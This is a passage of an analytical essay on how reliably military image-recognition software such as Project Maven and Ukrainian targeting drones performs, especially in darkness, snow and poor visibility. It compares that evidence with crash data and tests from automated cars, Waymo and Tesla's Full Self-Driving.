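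The display made the errors worse. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each video frame separately, so a box appeared when it detected an object and vanished when it did not. The flickering distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. The Maven team then sent someone experienced in drone analysis to work beside them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon or anything else the person was carrying on their shoulder.

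During a later live raid, Maven detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. This shows that software can detect something several trained people miss, but not that it was better at searching. Manson also says that the early version picked up "everything", and a detector that marks enough bushes will eventually mark one with a person in it. Judging the software's value would require knowing how many empty bushes it marked on the same raid.

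A second case is closer to a fair comparison. American forces called off an imminent drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken about 40 seconds to notice him. When the Maven team ran the software on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second, according to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026).

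The software and the analyst had the same pictures, but the choice of clip probably favoured the software, because people remember this clip for the analyst's slowness. A proper test would include clips in which analysts reacted at once, and would count the software's false alarms during those 40 seconds. Neither NPR nor The Economist reports what time of day the clip was filmed.

Manson also told NPR that the software sometimes found US Marines in a battle quickly enough for officers to account for them before calling in a missile. This is the most direct evidence that Maven has helped prevent friendly fire. Accounting for the Marines also depended on people knowing that they were in the area and how many to look for.

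Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until 2021, argued that the military could improve the software only by using it in real wars before it was reliable. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, calls the decision to do so one of Cukor's most controversial. He had a point about data, since old drone footage sat in cupboards in formats the new systems could not use. But because of the early failures, Maven lost the trust of the people it was supposed to help.

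### From desert to jungle to snow

Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, according to The Economist's review. People had walked across dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan but in front of thick green jungle in the Philippines. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson gave the Philippines figure as "30 percent accuracy or lower" and said the objects were different too.

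In Ukraine, the models had trouble with tanks, objects in snow, and tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Because of the last problem, the models could not be used to assess damage. If a network has only the label "tank" and applies it to a burnt-out hull, a commander may waste a missile on a wreck.

| Place | Reported score | What was new to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% | Comparatively little: dry ground like that in much of its training data |
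| Philippines | 30% or lower | Green background, different objects |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | Russian tanks, damaged vehicles, snow |
| Ukraine, after retraining | Higher, but no public figure | |

The table shows the same pattern as the benchmarks, where a detector's score could halve when the place or viewing height changed. But the scores may not all measure the same thing. The Economist calls the first figure a "success rate", while Manson uses "accuracy" for the Philippines and "detection scores" for Ukraine. The scores are therefore a poor basis for concluding that snow is harder for software than jungle, or for working out how much of the drop in Ukraine came from snow and how much from the tanks.

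To fix this, the US military collected more satellite images of Ukraine, including many of the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv. Companies including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services then retrained their models on the new images, sometimes overnight. Manson told The Wire China that the scores "started to come back up", but that it took time.

Training a single model might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's review. At one minute per image, 20 people would need more than eight hours to label them. The Maven team first tried volunteers from the armed services, but they labelled images inconsistently, and some became so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven's image work, later offered a contract worth $700 million for labelling alone.

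The convoy quickly supplied many pictures of the right vehicles, but a column on an open road is an unusually easy scene. A model trained mostly on such pictures might do badly on a single tank under trees. The public accounts do not give separate scores for these two kinds of scene.

Network delays could also make a correct detection useless. Manson told NPR's *Fresh Air* (2026) that the platform in Ukraine often lagged by eight seconds because its data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times. A vehicle at 36 km/h travels 80 metres in that time. Better recognition would not have helped with the delay, so engineers had to fix it separately.

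By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing Ukraine what it called "points of interest", which were possible targets with a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus reports 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The numbers show that Maven had become useful to the corps, but not how many of the points were real targets. They also don't show how many the corps would have found without image recognition, because the platform drew on intercepted signals and other sources as well.

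The best clue to the number of false alarms comes from The Economist's review, which said that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. In an area of 10 by 10 km, that would be 1,000 false detections. If the area contained 50 Russian vehicles and Maven found them all, fewer than 5% of its detections would be correct. The real share depends on how many vehicles there were and whether the figure applies to all Maven's models or only some. Even so, a false-alarm rate per square kilometre is more useful than an accuracy figure alone, because commanders can use it to estimate how much checking a search will require.

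### The figures of 84%, 60% and 30%

The most widely quoted comparison between Maven and people comes from Manson's February 2024 article for Bloomberg. It put soldiers' accuracy at 84%, Maven's at about 60% and Maven's in snow at under 30%. Other outlets have repeated these figures with slight changes.

*NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), published in the Kyiv Independent, reports that soldiers using various types of images correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy is closer to 60%, and 30% in snowy conditions. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the figures for "objects" rather than tanks, and Air Force Times refers to "bad weather or poor visibility" rather than snow.

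| Account | What Maven had to identify | When its score dropped |
|---|---|---|
| York | Tanks | In snow |
| *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* | Objects | Outside deserts, with no figure given |
| Air Force Times | Objects | In bad weather or poor visibility |

The original figure was about snow, though a reader of the last version could reasonably take it to include fog or darkness. Snow can lie on the ground on a clear day, when it changes the background and may cover part of a vehicle but does not reduce visibility. In a thermal image, uniformly cold snow might even make a tank with a running engine easier to detect. The figure therefore provides little evidence about weather in general and none about night.

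The comparison also lacks a human score in snow, so the published figures don't show whether Maven's accuracy fell to 30% because the pictures were hard to interpret or because the software was weak. If soldiers' accuracy also fell, from 84% to 40%, that would suggest the pictures were hard, whereas a score of 80% would suggest a weakness in the software. The physics and the benchmarks make the second explanation plausible, because Maven had trained mainly on deserts.

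The public accounts also leave it unclear what "identify" meant. The soldiers and the software may have had to search a wide scene for tanks, or only to name a vehicle that someone had already located. The accounts do not state which sensors took the pictures, how long the soldiers had to look, or how many false alarms the soldiers and the software each raised.

The number of test pictures also matters. If Maven correctly identified 6 of 20 tanks in snow, its score would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. If it identified 12 of 20 in other conditions, the interval would be 36% to 81%. These intervals overlap, so the test would be too small to measure the effect of snow. With the same scores on 200 pictures in each condition, the intervals would be about 24% to 37% and 53% to 67%, and the difference would be clear.

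Even if the figures are right, the software could be more useful than the soldiers. Suppose satellite images of a region contain 1,000 tanks, spread evenly, and the soldiers have time to look at a tenth of the images. If they find 84% of the tanks in those images, they find 84. Software that checks every image and finds 60% of the tanks finds 600. Manson says that Maven's developers made a similar argument, and it is a good one as long as someone has time to remove the false alarms. It supports the claim that software detects things people miss, but not the claim that it is better at identifying them.

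More recent public figures mostly measure speed. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. CSIS reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, but gives no error rate for the software that helped find them.

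### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

A person must approve a target before Maven Smart System can be used to strike it. The value of that check depends on how carefully the person looks. Kraus quotes a passage from Manson's book in which an officer recalls rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

This is one officer's recollection, but it shows that an army can keep a person in the process who does little more than agree. The officer was not necessarily careless, since a row of tanks on a road takes a second to confirm and he may have been working through a batch of obvious cases. Judging how careful he was would require knowing how many detections he rejected and how many of those he accepted were wrong.

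The US military could measure how well officers catch false detections by adding known ones to those they review. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into images of ordinary bags. An officer who accepted most of the planted errors would add little protection. Neither Manson's interviews nor the CSIS guide includes results from such a test.

A large number of detections can put pressure on an officer to check each one quickly. In the invented area with 1,050 detections, 50 of them real vehicles, checking them all would take just under an hour at three seconds each and almost nine hours at 30 seconds each.

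Probasco (2024) studied how the 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven in *Building the Tech Coalition*. The ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a passage quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. One person making those decisions in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each. The corps' targeting team had about 20 people in its exercises. If they split the decisions equally, with one person per decision, they would have 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to look at a picture again, but often too little to ask another unit what it knows about a building.

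CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is possible if the time saved comes from work that doesn't improve accuracy. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An officer who no longer has to copy coordinates between eight or nine systems could use that time to check the target. Manson, however, told GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

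The software has also taken over some steps that people used to perform. When Manson visited the corps in 2023 and 2024, its officers described a decision process that had involved people at six points. Computers were replacing them at three of these, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike, but more of the commander's information about the target came from software.

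On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The strike is therefore not evidence about machine vision at night, whether or not Maven played a part.

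### Locking on to a target in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers use "AI targeting" to describe two different abilities. Most of the drones follow a target that a person has chosen, and few makers claim that a drone can reliably find and choose one by itself.

Lock-on is useful because of jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and enemy jammers or a hill can cut the radio link just before it arrives. In a typical system, the software takes over in four steps:

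1. The pilot sees a target on the screen and places a marker on it.
2. The software stores the small patch of the image around the marker.
3. In every new frame, it looks for the area that best matches the stored patch, and updates the patch as the target grows larger.
4. The autopilot steers so that the match stays in the right part of the picture.

The simplest trackers do not identify what they are following, so if the pilot marks a tractor, the drone will fly into the tractor. The pilot still has to recognize the target, and the software takes over the steering only for the last few seconds.

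Tracking is easier than recognition, but it can fail. A drone flying at 90 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, or 600 frames at 30 frames a second. If a tracker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the target in each frame, independent of the other frames, it would lose the target at least once in 45% of attacks. Many trackers can find the target again, so the real failure rate could be much lower. Smoke, trees or a burning wreck beside the target would raise it.

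The pilot has to recognise the target before the link fails, which is harder in the dark. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian firm whose module takes over for the last 500 metres, also sells a night version with a thermal camera. With the 256-pixel Kurbas camera and the 50-degree lens assumed earlier, a vehicle 2.3 metres high would be just over one pixel high at 500 metres. The pilot would have to fly closer, use a narrower lens or rely on another drone to identify the warm spot.

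Lock-on can therefore make a recognition error harder to correct. A pilot who keeps control all the way to the target might see at 50 metres that the vehicle is an ambulance and turn away, but can't do so if the link has already failed. The farther the software flies alone, the less detail the pilot has when deciding whether to attack.

No independently checked hit rate for The Fourth Law's drones appears to be public. A useful rate would cover all the drones launched, including those that lost their target, with separate figures for day and night. It would also need to be compared with the rate for ordinary drones flown by equally good pilots under similar jamming. Videos of successful hits, which makers can select, don't provide these figures.

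### Drones that choose for themselves

To choose its own target, a drone has to search the scene, detect and classify an object, and decide whether to attack. It needs a detector with few false alarms, which may have to run on a small onboard computer. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, has given the best public estimate of how well this works in Ukraine.

Matviyuk told Air Force Times in 2026 that "automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more," and blamed camouflage. As a maker, he has more reason to exaggerate his product's success than its failures, so the remark deserves more weight than an advertisement. But he did not give the number of flights or mention false alarms or darkness, and "capture" could mean either detecting a target or locking on to it. The figure applies to targets that Russian soldiers were trying to hide, which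 is normal at the front but rare in benchmark images.

Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works better in large offensives, when many vehicles are in the open. His company leaves the final strike to an operator, which he said is to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times also leaves the final strike to an operator. A human operator also makes military sense when a detector misses over half its targets, since a person may find some of the ones it missed.

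Some Ukrainian long-range drones use image recognition for navigation instead. According to York, a source told CNN in 2024 that each aircraft carried satellite and terrain data. A drone can compare the ground below with these data to work out where it is when jamming blocks satellite navigation. It can then hit a refinery whose location planners already know. Such a strike shows that the software can match a landscape, but it provides little evidence about whether the software could tell a tank from a tractor.

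The United States has tried to go further with drones for a possible war over Taiwan, where jamming might make remote control impossible. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". Developers had trained Maven's models on many pictures of Chinese ships, and the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But the software arrived late, was hard to fit to different drones and competed with the manufacturers' own software.

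Officials told Manson that they would accept more mistakes at sea than in a city. If all civilian ships had left a marked area, most of the remaining vessels would be hostile, and with that high base rate, even a detector that could not identify a ship's type might be good enough. This argument fails if a fishing boat has stayed behind or a friendly ship has entered the area. The drones also have to keep the target in view, and a drone boat with only one camera can lose it when a drop of spray lands on the lens.

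## What road vehicles show about machine vision at night

Cars that use software to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles drive on public roads every night, and outsiders know much more about their mistakes than about those of military drones. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which such software was active shortly before impact. Insurers and motoring organisations also test cars on closed tracks, choosing the conditions and counting the errors themselves.

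The public record still has gaps. Tesla accounts for 85% of all reports on driver-assistance systems, or nearly 4,000 crashes, but blacks out the crash description in 99.9% of them, according to ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto*. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost nothing. A letter from US Senator Markey's office says that Tesla receives no data from a car whose communications equipment is destroyed in the crash, so the company's own safety figures may leave out some of the worst cases. Armed forces have a similar problem with attack drones, because the only data left is what the drone transmitted before it exploded.

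### Crashes at dawn and dusk

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 involving vehicles driven by people. The accidents happened between 2016 and 2022, mainly in California, according to *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2024). In a matched case-control study, researchers pair each case with others that are similar in chosen respects, then look for the remaining differences.

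Automated vehicles did better than human drivers in most comparable situations. The exceptions were turning, when their odds of an accident were 1.98 times those of human drivers, and driving at dawn or dusk, when they were 5.25 times as high. Low sun shining into the cameras is a plausible cause of the dawn and dusk result. That result does not cover full darkness.

Every vehicle in the study had crashed, so the figure of 5.25 describes the mix of accidents. It does not mean that automated vehicles crash five times as often per mile at dusk. In the invented example below, human drivers and automated vehicles cover the same distance.

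| Invented example | Accidents in daylight | Accidents at dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90 | 10 |
| Automated vehicles | 30 | 10 |

The automated vehicles are exactly as safe as people at dawn and dusk. But because they are much safer by day, the odds that an accident happens at dawn or dusk rather than in daylight are three times as high for them (10 to 30) as for people (10 to 90). Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge in their supplement that the number of accidents per distance travelled is also crucial.

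The small number of accidents makes the result less certain. The study covered 598 accidents of highly automated vehicles in California up to June 2023, and dawn and dusk take up only a small part of the day. For example, if 25 of 500 automated-vehicle accidents and 5 of 500 human ones happened at those times, the odds would be 5.2 times as high for automated vehicles, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 14. The study is reasonable evidence that changing light causes trouble for automated vehicles, but it can't estimate the size of the effect precisely.

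### Driverless taxis

Later data from driverless taxis are far more favourable. Waymo runs its taxis day and night with lidar, radar and cameras. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that across 220 million miles its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. Waymo's safety data to the end of that month cover about 271 million miles in five areas and show 95% fewer serious crashes. That is a reduction of 55 crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had 3.

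Three crashes are too few to divide by light condition. Waymo breaks down its public results by city and by 11 types of crash, but does not appear to separate day from night.

The totals still limit how bad the night results can be. In an analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If human drivers would have had 100 of these crashes, 30 of them in the dark, Waymo's cars would have had 8. Even if all 8 happened in the dark, that would be 73% fewer than the human drivers' 30. The figure of 30 is invented, and a lower one would weaken the limit, but the cars could hardly have had so few of these crashes if they were bad at detecting pedestrians at night.

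Better perception may explain only part of the difference. The human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while texting, which a Waymo car never does, and people who speed on empty roads late at night, when a Waymo car can keep to the limit. Waymo also did the comparison itself, although its analysis of 56.7 million miles passed review at a scientific journal.

### Automatic braking for pedestrians

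Automatic emergency braking is closer to a direct test of machine vision, because the car must detect a person in time to stop. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, had earlier found that these systems reduce the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that their effect is negligible on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so an average over day and night would hide the failure in the condition where the systems could save the most lives.

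*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, January 2025) reports tests for IIHS of how road lighting and pedestrians' clothing affect automatic braking. The researchers used three 2023 models, which Automotive Dive names as the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a dummy crossing the track. The crosswalk was unlit or lit at 10 or 20 lux. The US government recommends 20 lux, according to Safety+Health. The researchers changed the dummy's clothes between runs.

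IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests in which two of three cars struck a pedestrian dummy in most runs. Reflective clothing, which makes a pedestrian stand out to a human driver, sometimes made the dummy harder for the cars to recognise. The institute's president called this "untenable" because roadway workers and cyclists wear such clothes to be safe.

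The most likely explanation is that reflective strips return so much of the headlights' beam that the camera records a few bright bars instead of a person's outline. A human driver can infer that the moving bars are on somebody's jacket, but a network trained on few such images may recognize the person less reliably, even though the strips send more light to the camera. A thermal detector may similarly miss a person whose clothing breaks up their heat outline.

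The cars that the motoring organisation AAA tested in 2019 avoided none of the night-time impacts, but the newer cars it tested in 2025 avoided 60%, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing still had unpredictable effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. A track test cannot establish the journal's conclusion that the technology is "significantly reducing crashes" at night, because on real roads pedestrians step out from behind parked cars and drivers go faster than 25 mph. Crash records that include the newest models would settle the matter, but they take years to accumulate.

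### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A driver can compensate for a system's poor vision only if the system detects the problem and warns the driver in time. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does this. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, based on four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), dated 18 March, upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. It now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is looking into six more incidents that may be related.

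In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect that glare or airborne particles had impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. The software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash, and its own analysis suggested the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes.

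NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as glare, fog and dust. A footnote explains that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear ordinary rain. The definition therefore includes glare from a low afternoon sun but may exclude a dark road in clear air, so anyone who cites the investigation as proof that cameras fail at night has misread it.

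A car's crash at night may have little to do with how well its cameras see in the dark. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in California just before midnight and hit a parked police car, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on. Investigators have not confirmed that the software was active or established that the cameras' limits played any part.

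In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements about FSD, most from Tesla and some from its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk writes that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla argues that a computer must make all driving decisions because it never gets sleepy. The makers of military recognition software use the same argument about tired analysts. The argument supports the claim that software can notice things a tired person would miss, but a system that never tires can still fail to detect that dust has hidden the road.

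The letter also asks for data that a military buyer would need:

- the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the number of images of fog, glare and dust used to train and test the software that detects poor visibility, and how often it was right and wrong
- the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the warning to the driver
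- any loss of correct detections that resulted when Tesla reduced false braking

Tesla's warnings also involve a tradeoff between misses and false alarms. In 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. A less intrusive alert may make false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also overlook a valid warning. The regulator has also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of cameras. Its letter does not describe the document's conclusions.

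Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for the question about false braking to 23 September. The agency does not appear to have announced a recall or a final finding so far, so the defect remains an allegation.

### From the road to the battlefield

Fog and dust that hide a lorry from a car's camera will also hide it from a similar camera on a drone, and radar can help either vehicle. Waymo's extra sensors may explain the difference between its record and the Tesla crashes, but its software, routes and speeds also differ from Tesla's, and nine investigated crashes do not give a crash rate.

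Rare conditions can also make military software fail when no one is trying to fool it. Car makers had years of night driving to learn from, yet some of their systems still failed when people wore clothing that road workers wear every day. Many soldiers wear patches or tape that reflect infrared light so their own side can recognise them through night-vision devices. An army should test its software on soldiers wearing these markings, because people can't reliably judge what a network will detect from their own experience of what stands out at night.

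The failure to detect degraded vision resembles the high confidence scores that detectors can give to wrong answers. It may be more dangerous in a weapon than in a car, because a driver can see fog through the windscreen, while a drone operator usually has only the drone's own picture. Someone who receives a list of detections may not even have the picture.

Other parts of the road evidence apply poorly to military use. Waymo's cars work in cities that the company has mapped in detail, and they return with new recordings every day. A force that enters enemy territory may have few images of it in any weather. Soldiers also hide on purpose, unlike pedestrians, who want drivers to see them.

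A car can also slow down when its view is poor. If it can see only 40 metres ahead in fog on a wet road, it can stop within that distance from about 58 km/h, assuming half a second to react and braking at 4 metres per second squared. A fixed-wing drone would stall if it slowed too much. It can circle for another look, but this uses fuel and gives the enemy more time to shoot it down. The nearest military equivalent to braking is to hold fire, which Arkin counted among the advantages of robots. Holding fire is safe for a civilian in view but may endanger the soldiers the drone is supposed to protect.

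The two tasks also need different levels of recognition. A car should avoid a pedestrian, a deer or a fallen sofa, so it can often respond correctly to an object it cannot identify. False alarms still matter, since a car that brakes for shadows may be hit from behind. But a weapon must distinguish its target from everything else, and a detector good enough to prevent collisions with people could not distinguish soldiers from other people. The road data therefore support the claims about sensing and detection much more than those about classification and lawful conduct.

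Supporters of military machine vision can fairly cite AAA's results, because an improvement from zero to 60% in six years shows that the technology's poor performance at night can improve. But the car makers had the advantage of a test that did not change. Anyone could find out which situations the cars failed in, and the dummy did not behave differently once the car makers had fixed those failures.
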